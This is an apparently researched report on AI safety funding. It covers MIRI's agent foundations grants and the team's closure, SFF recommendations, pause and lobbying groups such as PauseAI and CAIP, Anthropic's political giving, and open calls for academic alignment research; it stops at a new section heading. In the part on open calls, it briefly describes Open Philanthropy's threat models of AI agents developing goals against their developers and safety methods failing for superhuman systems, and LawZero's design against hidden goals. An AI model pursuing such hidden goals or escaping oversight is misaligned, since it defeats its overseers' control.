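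Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the outside reviewer as a highly regarded machine learning researcher who admired logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisors were still skeptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It described the pros and cons much as before in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and in its record of the 2020 grant. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for the next two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

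The four grants total $14.6 million, but agent foundations received only part of that. The money was for MIRI's general support, and from 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused mainly on a different program that relied much more on engineering. In December 2020 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that the newer program had "largely failed". His judgment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

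Over the same years, most of the field turned to prosaic alignment, the effort to align current machine learning systems and their likely successors. Open Philanthropy had leaned toward this approach since 2016, when its staff suspected that safety research would work best alongside cutting-edge machine learning. Language models then gave researchers something concrete to test. By 2025, Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund experiments on current models.

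### MIRI lets its own team go

MIRI was also losing hope, for a different reason. MIRI (2024) considered it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. It therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new aim, according to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), was an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

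Soon afterwards, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both.

Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI was hiring for communications at the time, and people who followed the organization believed it had ample savings. A member of its communications team told Roko that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

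Abram Demski, who works on the tiling problem, was one of the researchers who lost their jobs. He had spent much of the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future, and then on job and grant applications. A little over a month after leaving, he still had no funding. He set up a Patreon page for monthly support, partly because he preferred this to regularly justifying his work to grantmakers.

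The highest support tier was initially $50 a month. At that rate, a $120,000 salary would take 200 supporters, which a reader pointed out was a lot for such a small community. Others urged him to add more expensive tiers, and someone promptly signed up at $500 a month. The episode shows that an established researcher could lose his income when one employer changed its mind, but he appealed for support so soon after leaving that it isn't evidence that funders had considered and rejected him.

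Another commenter, who was helping the team find a fiscal sponsor, had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision. After talking to the researchers, the commenter concluded that they might be better off in an organization that believed in their work. At the time, the researchers had no leader or shared agenda. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $165,000 for technical research at a successor network, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), and $79,000 for the network's work on algorithm design. The $244,000 total would pay perhaps two researchers for a year.

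### How much MIRI's decision proves

The case that low funding reflects a field's merits is stronger for agent foundations than for most neglected work. Open Philanthropy examined it closely, consulted specialists and still funded it for years. The organization that knew it best then decided that other work was more urgent. Both also thought time was short. If a research program needs 15 years, a funder who sees a 60 percent chance of having that long should value it four times as highly as one who sees a 15 percent chance, even if they agree about the mathematics.

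However, a MIRI staff member, replying to comments on the announcement, still considered agent foundations net-positive. MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. They were also pessimistic about technical alignment in general, and thought most of the field was working on topics that missed the main difficulties. A funder that relies on MIRI's judgment would therefore have reason to doubt its own grants for prosaic work as well. It would need another reason to prefer prosaic work, such as its own advisors' view that research on current systems is more likely to help.

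MIRI's new strategy could even make theory more valuable. One commenter was surprised that an organization seeking a pause would not sponsor research on the problems people would need to solve during it. The commenter who had drafted the open letter similarly argued that if AI systems soon speed up alignment work, it would help to have well-posed mathematical questions ready for them. MIRI's choice makes sense if getting a pause is the hardest part, but a donor who thinks others will secure one could reasonably pay for the theory.

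MIRI's doubts also apply most directly to its own agenda. Newer theoretical work includes natural abstractions and singular learning theory. Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that very different minds will form many of the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study why neural networks settle on some solutions rather than others during training. Neither came out of the team that MIRI closed, so Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism about that team is weak evidence against them. But researchers can test singular learning theory on existing networks, so even a clear success for that theory would not settle whether the tiling problem deserves more money.

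### Who can judge the mathematics?

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that few people clearly had the background to assess MIRI's work. It found only one outside reviewer for a paper on formal proof, who thought the paper was technically impressive. No outside reviewer saw the work on logical induction, because it was unpublished and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million, partly because it had found another qualified researcher to read MIRI's work, and the logical induction result impressed that researcher.

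MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. But MIRI could make the same argument if its research were bad, and a funder can't be expected to pay indefinitely for work that only the people doing it can judge. The enthusiastic 2017 review also shows that MIRI could impress a strong outsider when it had a strong result.

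Secrecy made such results harder to recognize. Demski wrote that MIRI's highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and that the lack of feedback had probably slowed the research significantly. He planned to publish more and to hold more of his research calls in public. Publishing should also make it easier for funders to find reviewers for the work.

Small donors have trouble judging the research too. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS explains why he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. He thought unconventional basic research could be critical if AI capabilities jumped suddenly or more practical alignment methods failed, and he had seen large funders move away from agent foundations. But he didn't know how to evaluate such research and preferred to leave the choice to experts. He gave the minimum PIBBSS had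 asked for, partly because it already had a large budget.

Kidd worried that PIBBSS was drifting toward mainstream research on the inner workings of AI models, which might be easier to fund. Its co-founder Nora Ammann answered that the change came from her disappointment with its first two years of research. She still believed in theory, but had seen many attractive ideas lead nowhere because researchers had no way to check their progress against the real world. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also preferred frequent contact with current AI systems to long periods of philosophy followed by mathematics.

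Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on such immediate feedback. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a good deal from the engineering of their day. That reply is persuasive for theories of heat engines or communication, where working machines already existed, but less so for AI systems far more capable than people, which nobody can study yet. Still, Ammann's objection is hard to dismiss as a grantmaker's failure to understand the subject, since it comes from someone who spent years supporting theory.

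The claim that funders give up too early is also weaker here than it seems. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI covered two or three years, which is short for mathematics, but Open Philanthropy kept renewing them despite its reservations. MIRI caused the main interruption in 2024.

### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

The clearest figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The table lists grants for agent foundations and closely related theory.

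| Recipient | Recommended | Part that required matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | – |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell (two grants) | $488,000 | – |
| AFFINE (two grants) | $244,000 | – |
| James Payor | $202,000 | – |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | – |
| Topos Institute, mathematics | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Timaeus, singular learning theory | $276,000 | $206,000 |
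| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

The first five rows, which are closest to agent foundations in the narrow sense, add up to $1.67 million, or about 5 percent of the round. At $150,000 each, that would pay 11 researchers for a year before any other costs. The total equals about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety that year.

These researchers had support from more than one recommender. Recommenders in the Main Track directed $634,000 to them and those in the Freedom Track $691,000, and most of the rest came from the average of all recommenders' scores. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six people in the Main Track. SFF doesn't show how each of them voted, but MIRI was to receive half of the Eisenstat grant on that program's behalf, so it had evidently kept some ties to this kind of research.

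PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS* records three grants from Open Philanthropy in May 2025, totaling $1.69 million, for PrincInt's summer fellowship. The total is almost exactly what SFF recommended for the narrower group, but the fellowship covers much more than agent foundations. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with AI safety mentors. The grants came from Open Philanthropy's budget for training and field-building rather than its technical research program, so a search of its technical grants would miss them.

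Governments have become another source of funding. The UK's Alignment Project supports research in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Its backers include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious science. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one project in which economists from Yale and MIT will study how rules, incentives and deliberate limits on memory could shape an AI system's behavior, and another in which physicists at Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Both are theoretical but have clear links to systems people can build. AISI judged applications partly on feasibility and "actionability", which probably favors such projects over work on the tiling problem.

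The biggest grant for alignment theory, Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, is almost 100 times what SFF recommended for the narrower group in 2025. Resolution may eventually work on some of the same questions, but the grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving now rates agent foundations more highly.

It is harder to tell whether agent foundations could use more money well. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of a 2025 budget $15 million larger, Timaeus would have received another $450,000, the Topos Institute $260,000, and the charity that handles Payor's grant only $40,000. The fund's recommenders saw more room for growth in Timaeus and Topos than in Payor's research. The list doesn't reliably show what AFFINE, Wentworth or Lorell would have received, because their sponsors also handle other projects.

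Funding has probably improved since then. If the researchers in the first five rows kept the same share of SFF's much larger main round in 2026, they received about $3 million. They can also apply to Lightcone Commons, but it and SFF both depend heavily on Jaan Tallinn. The field is therefore still vulnerable to one donor changing his mind, much as it was to MIRI changing its mind.

Newcomers have a harder time. Kidd thought it took 12 to 24 months to train people who can connect abstract theory with experiments, and that AI safety organizations had little demand for them. PrincInt's summer fellowship lasts three months, as does the winter one announced in *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*. PrincInt also offers two-year positions in Toronto, with salaries of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars, but only for work on the mathematics of neural networks. Someone who wants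 to spend two years learning enough to work on the tiling problem would still have to persuade SFF, Lightcone Commons or individual donors to fund this.

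## Pause campaigns, protest and political advocacy

When MIRI turned to campaigning for a halt to AI development, it joined a small number of organizations that try to change what governments and the public do about AI. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, holds protests and organizes local volunteers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed the general public in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied congressional staff to support particular laws. Super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money, try to elect sympathetic candidates.

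Protest, public communication, lobbying and election spending appeal to different donors, and US law restricts some of them far more than others. Estimates of their total funding are rough, and some funders leave political grants out of their public lists. A former CAIP staff member guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of all AI safety spending, but thought the share could be from 1 to 15 percent.

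### What US law allows

A 501(c)(3) is a US nonprofit whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Most are public charities, which usually raise money from many sources. A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), but its money usually comes from one person, family or company, and it faces stricter rules on politics. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, but the organization may lobby without limit.

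| Activity | Private foundation | Public charity | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful protest outside an AI company's office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A film about the dangers of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A meeting to ask a senator's staff to support a bill | Not directly | Yes, up to a limit | Yes |
| An advertisement asking people to vote for a candidate | No | No | Yes, if elections are not its main activity |

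A public charity can choose to have its lobbying limit set by a formula: 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year. Under the formula, a charity of that size could spend up to $230,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), it could spend its whole budget on lobbying, including these appeals to the public.

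A private foundation can't pay a group to lobby a senator's staff, but it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying within its legal limit. It can also fund a charitable project at a 501(c)(4), such as a study, if it checks how the group spends the money. Rich donors can give their own money to lobbying groups, candidates or super PACs.

These rules make lobbying and elections harder to fund, especially because many donor-advised funds and employer matching programs can't give to a 501(c)(4). But they did not stop Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, from making large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) for both its 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. ARI focuses on bills that already have broad support, such as funding for voluntary safety standards. The law is an even weaker explanation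 for a shortage of protest funding, since a foundation may pay for a peaceful march.

### PauseAI and its national groups

PauseAI lists donations, merchandise sales and grants as its income sources. Its first financial year runs from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and the annual report is due within six months after that, so its first accounts may not have been available to outsiders until mid-2026. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder.

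PauseAI reports more than 100 volunteers, over 40 media appearances and more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects. It also obtained free advertising from Google worth $10,000 a month. PauseAI's international organization had no full-time employees in late 2024.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. Joseph Miller, who runs it, reported that the international organization had paid all its expenses so far but could do so only until the end of June 2026. The national groups were becoming separate legal entities that had to raise their own money, and PauseAI UK had no funding after June.

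Miller also says that a large fraction of the money available to PauseAI UK comes on the condition that the donor remains publicly anonymous. He thinks there can be legitimate reasons for this. A donor may work for an AI company and fear retaliation, or may also fund political insiders who don't want to be associated with protesters. PauseAI UK asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money comes from and whether they have major financial interests in AI, and its board must approve the gift. Public grant lists will miss anonymous donations, so they probably understate pause campaigns' funding.

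PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore. It ran short of money in late 2024, when SFF's main round gave it nothing even though several SFF Speculators had already made it quick grants. This suggests it had a few keen supporters among SFF's evaluators but too little support among the recommenders. That year it did well in an online vote in which effective altruists chose charities to share a prize fund, but it finished just outside the places that won money.

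A year later Elmore planned to spend $440,000 in 2026, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million to hire more people and build up reserves. When a reader described PauseAI US as struggling to raise money, she objected that it had many funders, including FLI and SFF, and a healthier mix than most charities that depend on Open Philanthropy or LTFF. The largest funder's refusal had clearly not left the organization without support, though her account doesn't show that it has all the money it could use.

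### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP took a more conventional approach. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and by early 2025 it had ten staff, including former congressional aides. Its model bill would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and create a government office that could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. CAIP did not ask for a pause. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that congressional staff responded to talk of a ban with blank stares but were interested in mandatory audits.

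In May 2025 he appealed to the public for money. CAIP cost $133,000 a month to run and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Its funding had fallen by more than half, and eight funders had turned it down that year: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang.

This shocked Green-Lowe because raising money had been so easy. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. It took him about 80 hours to find a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. Before the money disappeared, he had chosen a team size that seemed cautious at the time.

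He says none of the eight could give him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some had found better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was not worth funding. It is hard to blame a general dislike of outspoken advocacy, because MIRI, one of the eight, was itself campaigning for something far more radical.

Both sides could cite CAIP's record. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and appeared in 46 news stories. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills became law. Green-Lowe attributed this to an unusually unproductive Congress, and argued that CAIP was building relationships that would matter after a disaster or a frightening near miss. He thought safety advocates had wasted such an opportunity in spring 2023 because they had neither a concrete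 bill nor a network to promote it.

The former staff member who estimated total advocacy spending said people familiar with CAIP's funding had told him that its own mistakes were the main problem. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and disagreements about direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. He also knew of no funder that had rejected CAIP without at least a brief evaluation. If he is right, CAIP lost its funding mainly because funders evaluated it and preferred other things, though some may have relied on hearsay.

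The Center for AI Policy later laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review draft laws in confidence and support a network of local advocates. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, a minimum of about $900,000.

### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

Green-Lowe expanded his appeal into a series of seven posts that made three main criticisms of AI safety funders. One was that they overvalue research. He estimated from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought research does little good if nobody brings it to lawmakers. A congressional aide may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so an aide who needs a good policy paper is unlikely to find it alone.

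He also argued that grantmakers lack political experience. Major funders employed about four academic researchers for every expert in advocacy. He asked them to explain how they could judge political groups without more staff who had done political work. Until they did, he urged private donors to evaluate such groups themselves.

Finally, he criticized how funders reach decisions. They mostly score governance grants informally, without written criteria, and few of their staff have worked in mainstream philanthropy. He sent this last post to the five largest institutional donors before publishing it, and says their corrections did not affect his main point.

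The second and third criticisms are plausible even if CAIP deserved to lose its funding. A former lobbyist on a grantmaking team might have been able to tell whether the 406 meetings had built influence. Written criteria would at least have given Green-Lowe a reason for each refusal. But neither change would necessarily have saved CAIP. Three researchers for every advocate is too many only if one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher.

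### The Rethink Priorities review

In 2025 Rethink Priorities published a review of AI safety work by Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, that covers 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organizations. In the summary, Dickens describes policy advocacy and communication as neglected, citing quick estimates that they receive less than 10 percent as much funding as research. He recommends talking to policymakers about extinction risk and drafting legislation for them. He found that many groups talk to policymakers, but some have at most one full-time person doing it. Very few write bills, and a contact who had done so told him that more people should.

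The review is much weaker evidence of neglect than its scope suggests. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad survey, but Dickens narrowed it to advocacy and animal welfare early on, partly because he already believed advocacy was more neglected than research. He says he made no serious attempt to measure spending on either. He had three months and no background in policy, and he spent about an hour on some topics that could each have filled a dissertation. He also cites Green-Lowe's LinkedIn estimate, so the review is not fully independent of CAIP's director.

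Dickens is open about thinking that a moratorium on frontier AI development would be the best outcome, though he says his main recommendations don't depend on this view. In late 2024 he planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to the international organization. The review is most useful as a list of who does what, and as an argument for advocacy from someone who has read widely about it.

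### Why funders hesitate

A clumsy campaign can turn one political party against AI safety or help pass a bad law, while a failed research project usually wastes only its own budget. The former CAIP staff member thought fear of such harm, more than outright opposition to advocacy, explained why funders held advocacy to such a high standard. He accepted that the risk justified some extra caution, but pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. CAIP had tried to limit the risk by working with both parties.

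The campaigners disagree about how hard a flawed law would be to fix. Dickens is not very worried because legislators can pass better laws later, and he found more historical cases where weak regulation led to stronger regulation than cases where it didn't. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it rarely repeals its laws. If he is right, any federal law would be unusually hard to undo, even a bad one, which makes a good one unusually valuable. Automatic expiry dates could reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad law, but they would also make good laws easier to lose.

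Funders also doubt that protest and lobbying work. Dickens's reading of research on protest movements suggests that peaceful protests tend to increase public support and violent ones to reduce it, but this is little evidence of whether a small group can affect AI policy. The evidence on lobbying is also thin. A 2009 book that Dickens cites found that most factors did not predict whether lobbying would succeed, although employing former policymakers was one of the better predictors. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* lists one recent success, the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws, among the influential projects that rely on philanthropy. But blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, so this success is weaker evidence that CAIP could get mandatory audits through Congress.

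Some grantmakers think quiet work achieves more. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and gave export controls on chips and a draft European code of practice as examples. But he also thought lack of political will was the greatest obstacle, and that people who expect AI to kill everyone should say so loudly and often. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal worried that if lobbyists win access by staying quiet, nobody will listen when they finally say what they mean.

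Scott Alexander worried that protests could damage relations with the AI companies. In a discussion of Dickens's donations in late 2024, he imagined OpenAI's executives deciding at a future meeting whether 10 or 20 percent of their AI systems should work on alignment. The executives might choose 10 percent if protesters had made safety seem like a hated enemy's cause. He was undecided, but leaned toward activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses, and toward preparing a pause campaign for a time when the danger is more obvious. His argument matters most if companies will make the crucial decisions voluntarily. It matters less to someone who expects them to ignore safety whenever it becomes expensive, because that person sees little goodwill to protect.

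### Elmore's charge about Anthropic

Elmore gives a much harsher explanation. She says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and she now believes it lied to her because it serves Anthropic's interests. She offers no document or statement from Open Philanthropy to support this accusation.

Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz has invested in the company. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal made a milder version of the argument, that funders with money or friends in AI companies may be biased against anything that would slow those companies down. The reader called Jaan Tallinn an obvious exception, as he invested early in Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

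Such ties could influence a funder without anyone lying. People who spend years among AI researchers may come to trust AI companies more than outsiders do, and hire colleagues who share that trust. But Open Philanthropy had other reasons to avoid protest, and it funded a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The available facts can't show how much the connection to Anthropic affected its decisions.

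### Where the new political money went in 2026

Anthropic became a major political donor in 2026. It gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that promotes AI safety and transparency, and later gave another $20 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Public First Action can use the money for public education and policy work, but not to support or oppose candidates.

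Donors funded election campaigning separately. Public First Action is linked to super PACs that support candidates from both parties who favor stronger safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to one of them, and several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter. Technology executives and investors back an opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation.

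Anthropic's $40 million would have funded CAIP for 25 years, or PauseAI US at its planned 2026 budget for about 90 years. This suggests that safety politics as a whole does have money, but the $40 million came from a company that the resulting laws would regulate, and Public First Action does not campaign for a pause.

Calls to slow down also came from inside the companies. Amodei proposed letting governments block the release of dangerous AI systems and requiring independent auditors to test systems first. This is close to the bill that CAIP was promoting when it ran out of money. CAIP's failure to find donors in 2025 therefore doesn't show that its policies were too extreme to attract serious support, though CAIP might not have helped to pass them even once they became popular a year later.

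Pause campaigns have received some money. FLI supports PauseAI, and SFF recommended a seven-figure sum for MIRI in 2025. But PauseAI's published budgets are a tiny fraction of what Public First Action has received, and the grassroots groups depend heavily on FLI. Dickens put FLI's endowment at $400 million in 2024, after a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI could easily fund every PauseAI group mentioned here, but a campaign that fails to persuade it has few other places to ask for a large grant. SFF became less dependable in 2026 because it halted quick grants to advocacy groups.

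Protest also became riskier to support. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Goldman reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He had also joined an online forum run by Stop AI, a more confrontational group, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after the organizers told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

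PauseAI and Stop AI differ sharply over breaking the law. Elmore had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Even so, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people without any call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought that ignoring people's concerns could make extremism worse, and warned against treating peaceful campaigners and violent extremists as one movement. A foundation worried about its reputation may not want to explain that distinction to a reporter, however carefully PauseAI vets its volunteers.

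## University researchers outside the effective altruist network

Many professors could do useful AI safety research but have never attended an effective altruist conference, posted on LessWrong or met a grantmaker. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, openly encourages their kind of work, unlike that of protest groups. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, it welcomed applicants who had "barely thought about" the topics listed. But a stranger may still have a worse chance of getting funded than someone whose work the grantmaker already knows.

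### How personal contacts affect grants

FAR.AI's program for distributing Open Philanthropy's money depends on personal contacts. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the organization considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has little capacity to evaluate proposals, though it plans to hold public calls. The four grantees it lists all work at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich), so academics can get funded this way, but only if a nominator has heard of them.

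Good Ventures also funded a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers on topics from the 2025 call. Redwood presumably chooses its collaborators, so a professor who wants to take part must first come to Redwood's attention.

Relying on referrals can make sense for a busy grantmaker but still leave most of the good proposals unread. Suppose a grantmaker receives 100 proposals and has time to investigate ten. Trusted researchers recommend ten, four of which are good. Nine of the other 90 are also good. Investigating the recommended ten finds four good projects, while investigating ten picked at random from the rest would find about one. But if the grantmaker investigates only the recommended ten, the other nine good proposals go unread.

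Contact with a grantmaker also improves proposals. Mendel, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who turned a request for $10,000 into a $1 million grant, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He suggests safety topics to promising researchers and encourages applicants to plan more ambitious projects. A colleague wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable people, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. A grantmaker can bring outsiders into the field this way, but only if he comes across them.

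Applicants also have to understand what the funder is worried about. Open Philanthropy described two threat models in its call, each an account of how a particular harm could come about. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, the methods that keep such agents safe stop working once AI systems far surpass people. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their projects to these scenarios.

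This can put off people with relevant skills. One topic was how to estimate the probability of misbehavior too rare to show up in ordinary testing. A statistician who estimates how often dams fail might have the right methods but not realize that they apply. Or they might propose to study rare errors in medical software and be turned down because the funder was worried about models that turn against their users.

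Open Philanthropy's call for proposals helped a good deal by explaining its terms, telling newcomers where to start reading, and requiring only 300 words at first. A commenter on Mendel's post uses it to help people who want to enter the field think of experiments. But Open Philanthropy said that its 21 topics were biased toward areas its evaluators knew, and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. A researcher with an unfamiliar approach therefore has to teach the evaluator as well as persuade them. Most professors never get a call with Coefficient Giving's staff, and a critic who had three thought such teaching rarely works, because the person explaining usually wants money.

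### The UK Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows how many researchers will apply when they don't need an introduction. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and later contributions brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The organizers wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that they had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community underrates. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the institute sought help from researchers in many fields, including some who might never have considered alignment.

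UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The average was fewer than two per institution, so interest extended beyond a handful of specialist centers. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in eight countries according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

AISI first assessed each application's relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical value and team. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, who helped them improve their reasoning, plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection. The sponsor gave outsiders something like the conversations Mendel has with his contacts, but only if their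 first application reached the shortlist.

AISI highlighted three winning projects. Two are by the Yale and MIT economists and the Stanford physicists described earlier. The third is by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building an AI system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals. The system also tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy the source is. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang are two of the four Canadian researchers who won.

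The highlighted winners may come from outside effective altruism, but they are well known. Bengio is among the best-known AI researchers in the world, and the AI Security Institute lists him as one of the project's seven expert advisers. Their stated role is to guide the project's direction, so his position is not evidence of favoritism. But five of the seven are professors, and academics also have networks. An open call might help eminent economists enter the field but do much less for a junior lecturer unknown in both networks.

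AISI promised another round in summer 2026 but has since closed applications. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who read about the awards in February and spent the spring preparing a proposal would have been unable to submit it to the program.

### Other open calls

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had closed even sooner. It accepted ordinary applications until April 15, and late ones until July 15 if they met a high bar. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million, and was prepared to spend more if the proposals were good enough. It offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, including money for new professors to set up their laboratories.

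The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding. Neither the call nor the team's later job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, gives the number of applications or the share of the money that went to universities. In the notice, the team reports substantial interest throughout the year and says that staff had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, which means some never got a full investigation.

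Universities did receive money from Coefficient Giving. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announces $412,500 over two years for research on making AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy gave out $15.7 million for alignment research on deep learning through an earlier open call, and at least 13 of the recipients worked at universities or similar institutes.

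Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academics. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton among the researchers on its 27 projects. Narayanan co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which is skeptical of many claims about AI, so the program evidently reached beyond people who share effective altruists' view of the risks. Bengio and Kolter also advise the Alignment Project, which again suggests that the same prominent academics appear in several programs.

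The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over the fund after the original manager announced it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners from over 100 proposals. Four are universities (Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto). Morgan State is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. But the other seven winners include Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which already had support from the usual AI safety funders. The Forum will spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

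| Call | Money | Proposals | Awards | Universities among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27M | over 800 | 60 | Many, including Yale, MIT and Stanford |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | about $40M planned | – | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10M | – | 27 projects | Several, including Princeton |
| AI Safety Fund, second group | over $5M | over 100 | 11 | 4 |

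OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning-enabled systems, both from 2023, were earlier attempts to draw academics into the field. Governments now also provide some of the money. The Alignment Project's backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, and a separate grant program at the AI Security Institute supports researchers at Oxford. These sources make academics less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but they partly overlap. Schmidt Sciences, for example, helped pay for both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund.

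### Overheads, short grants and computing power

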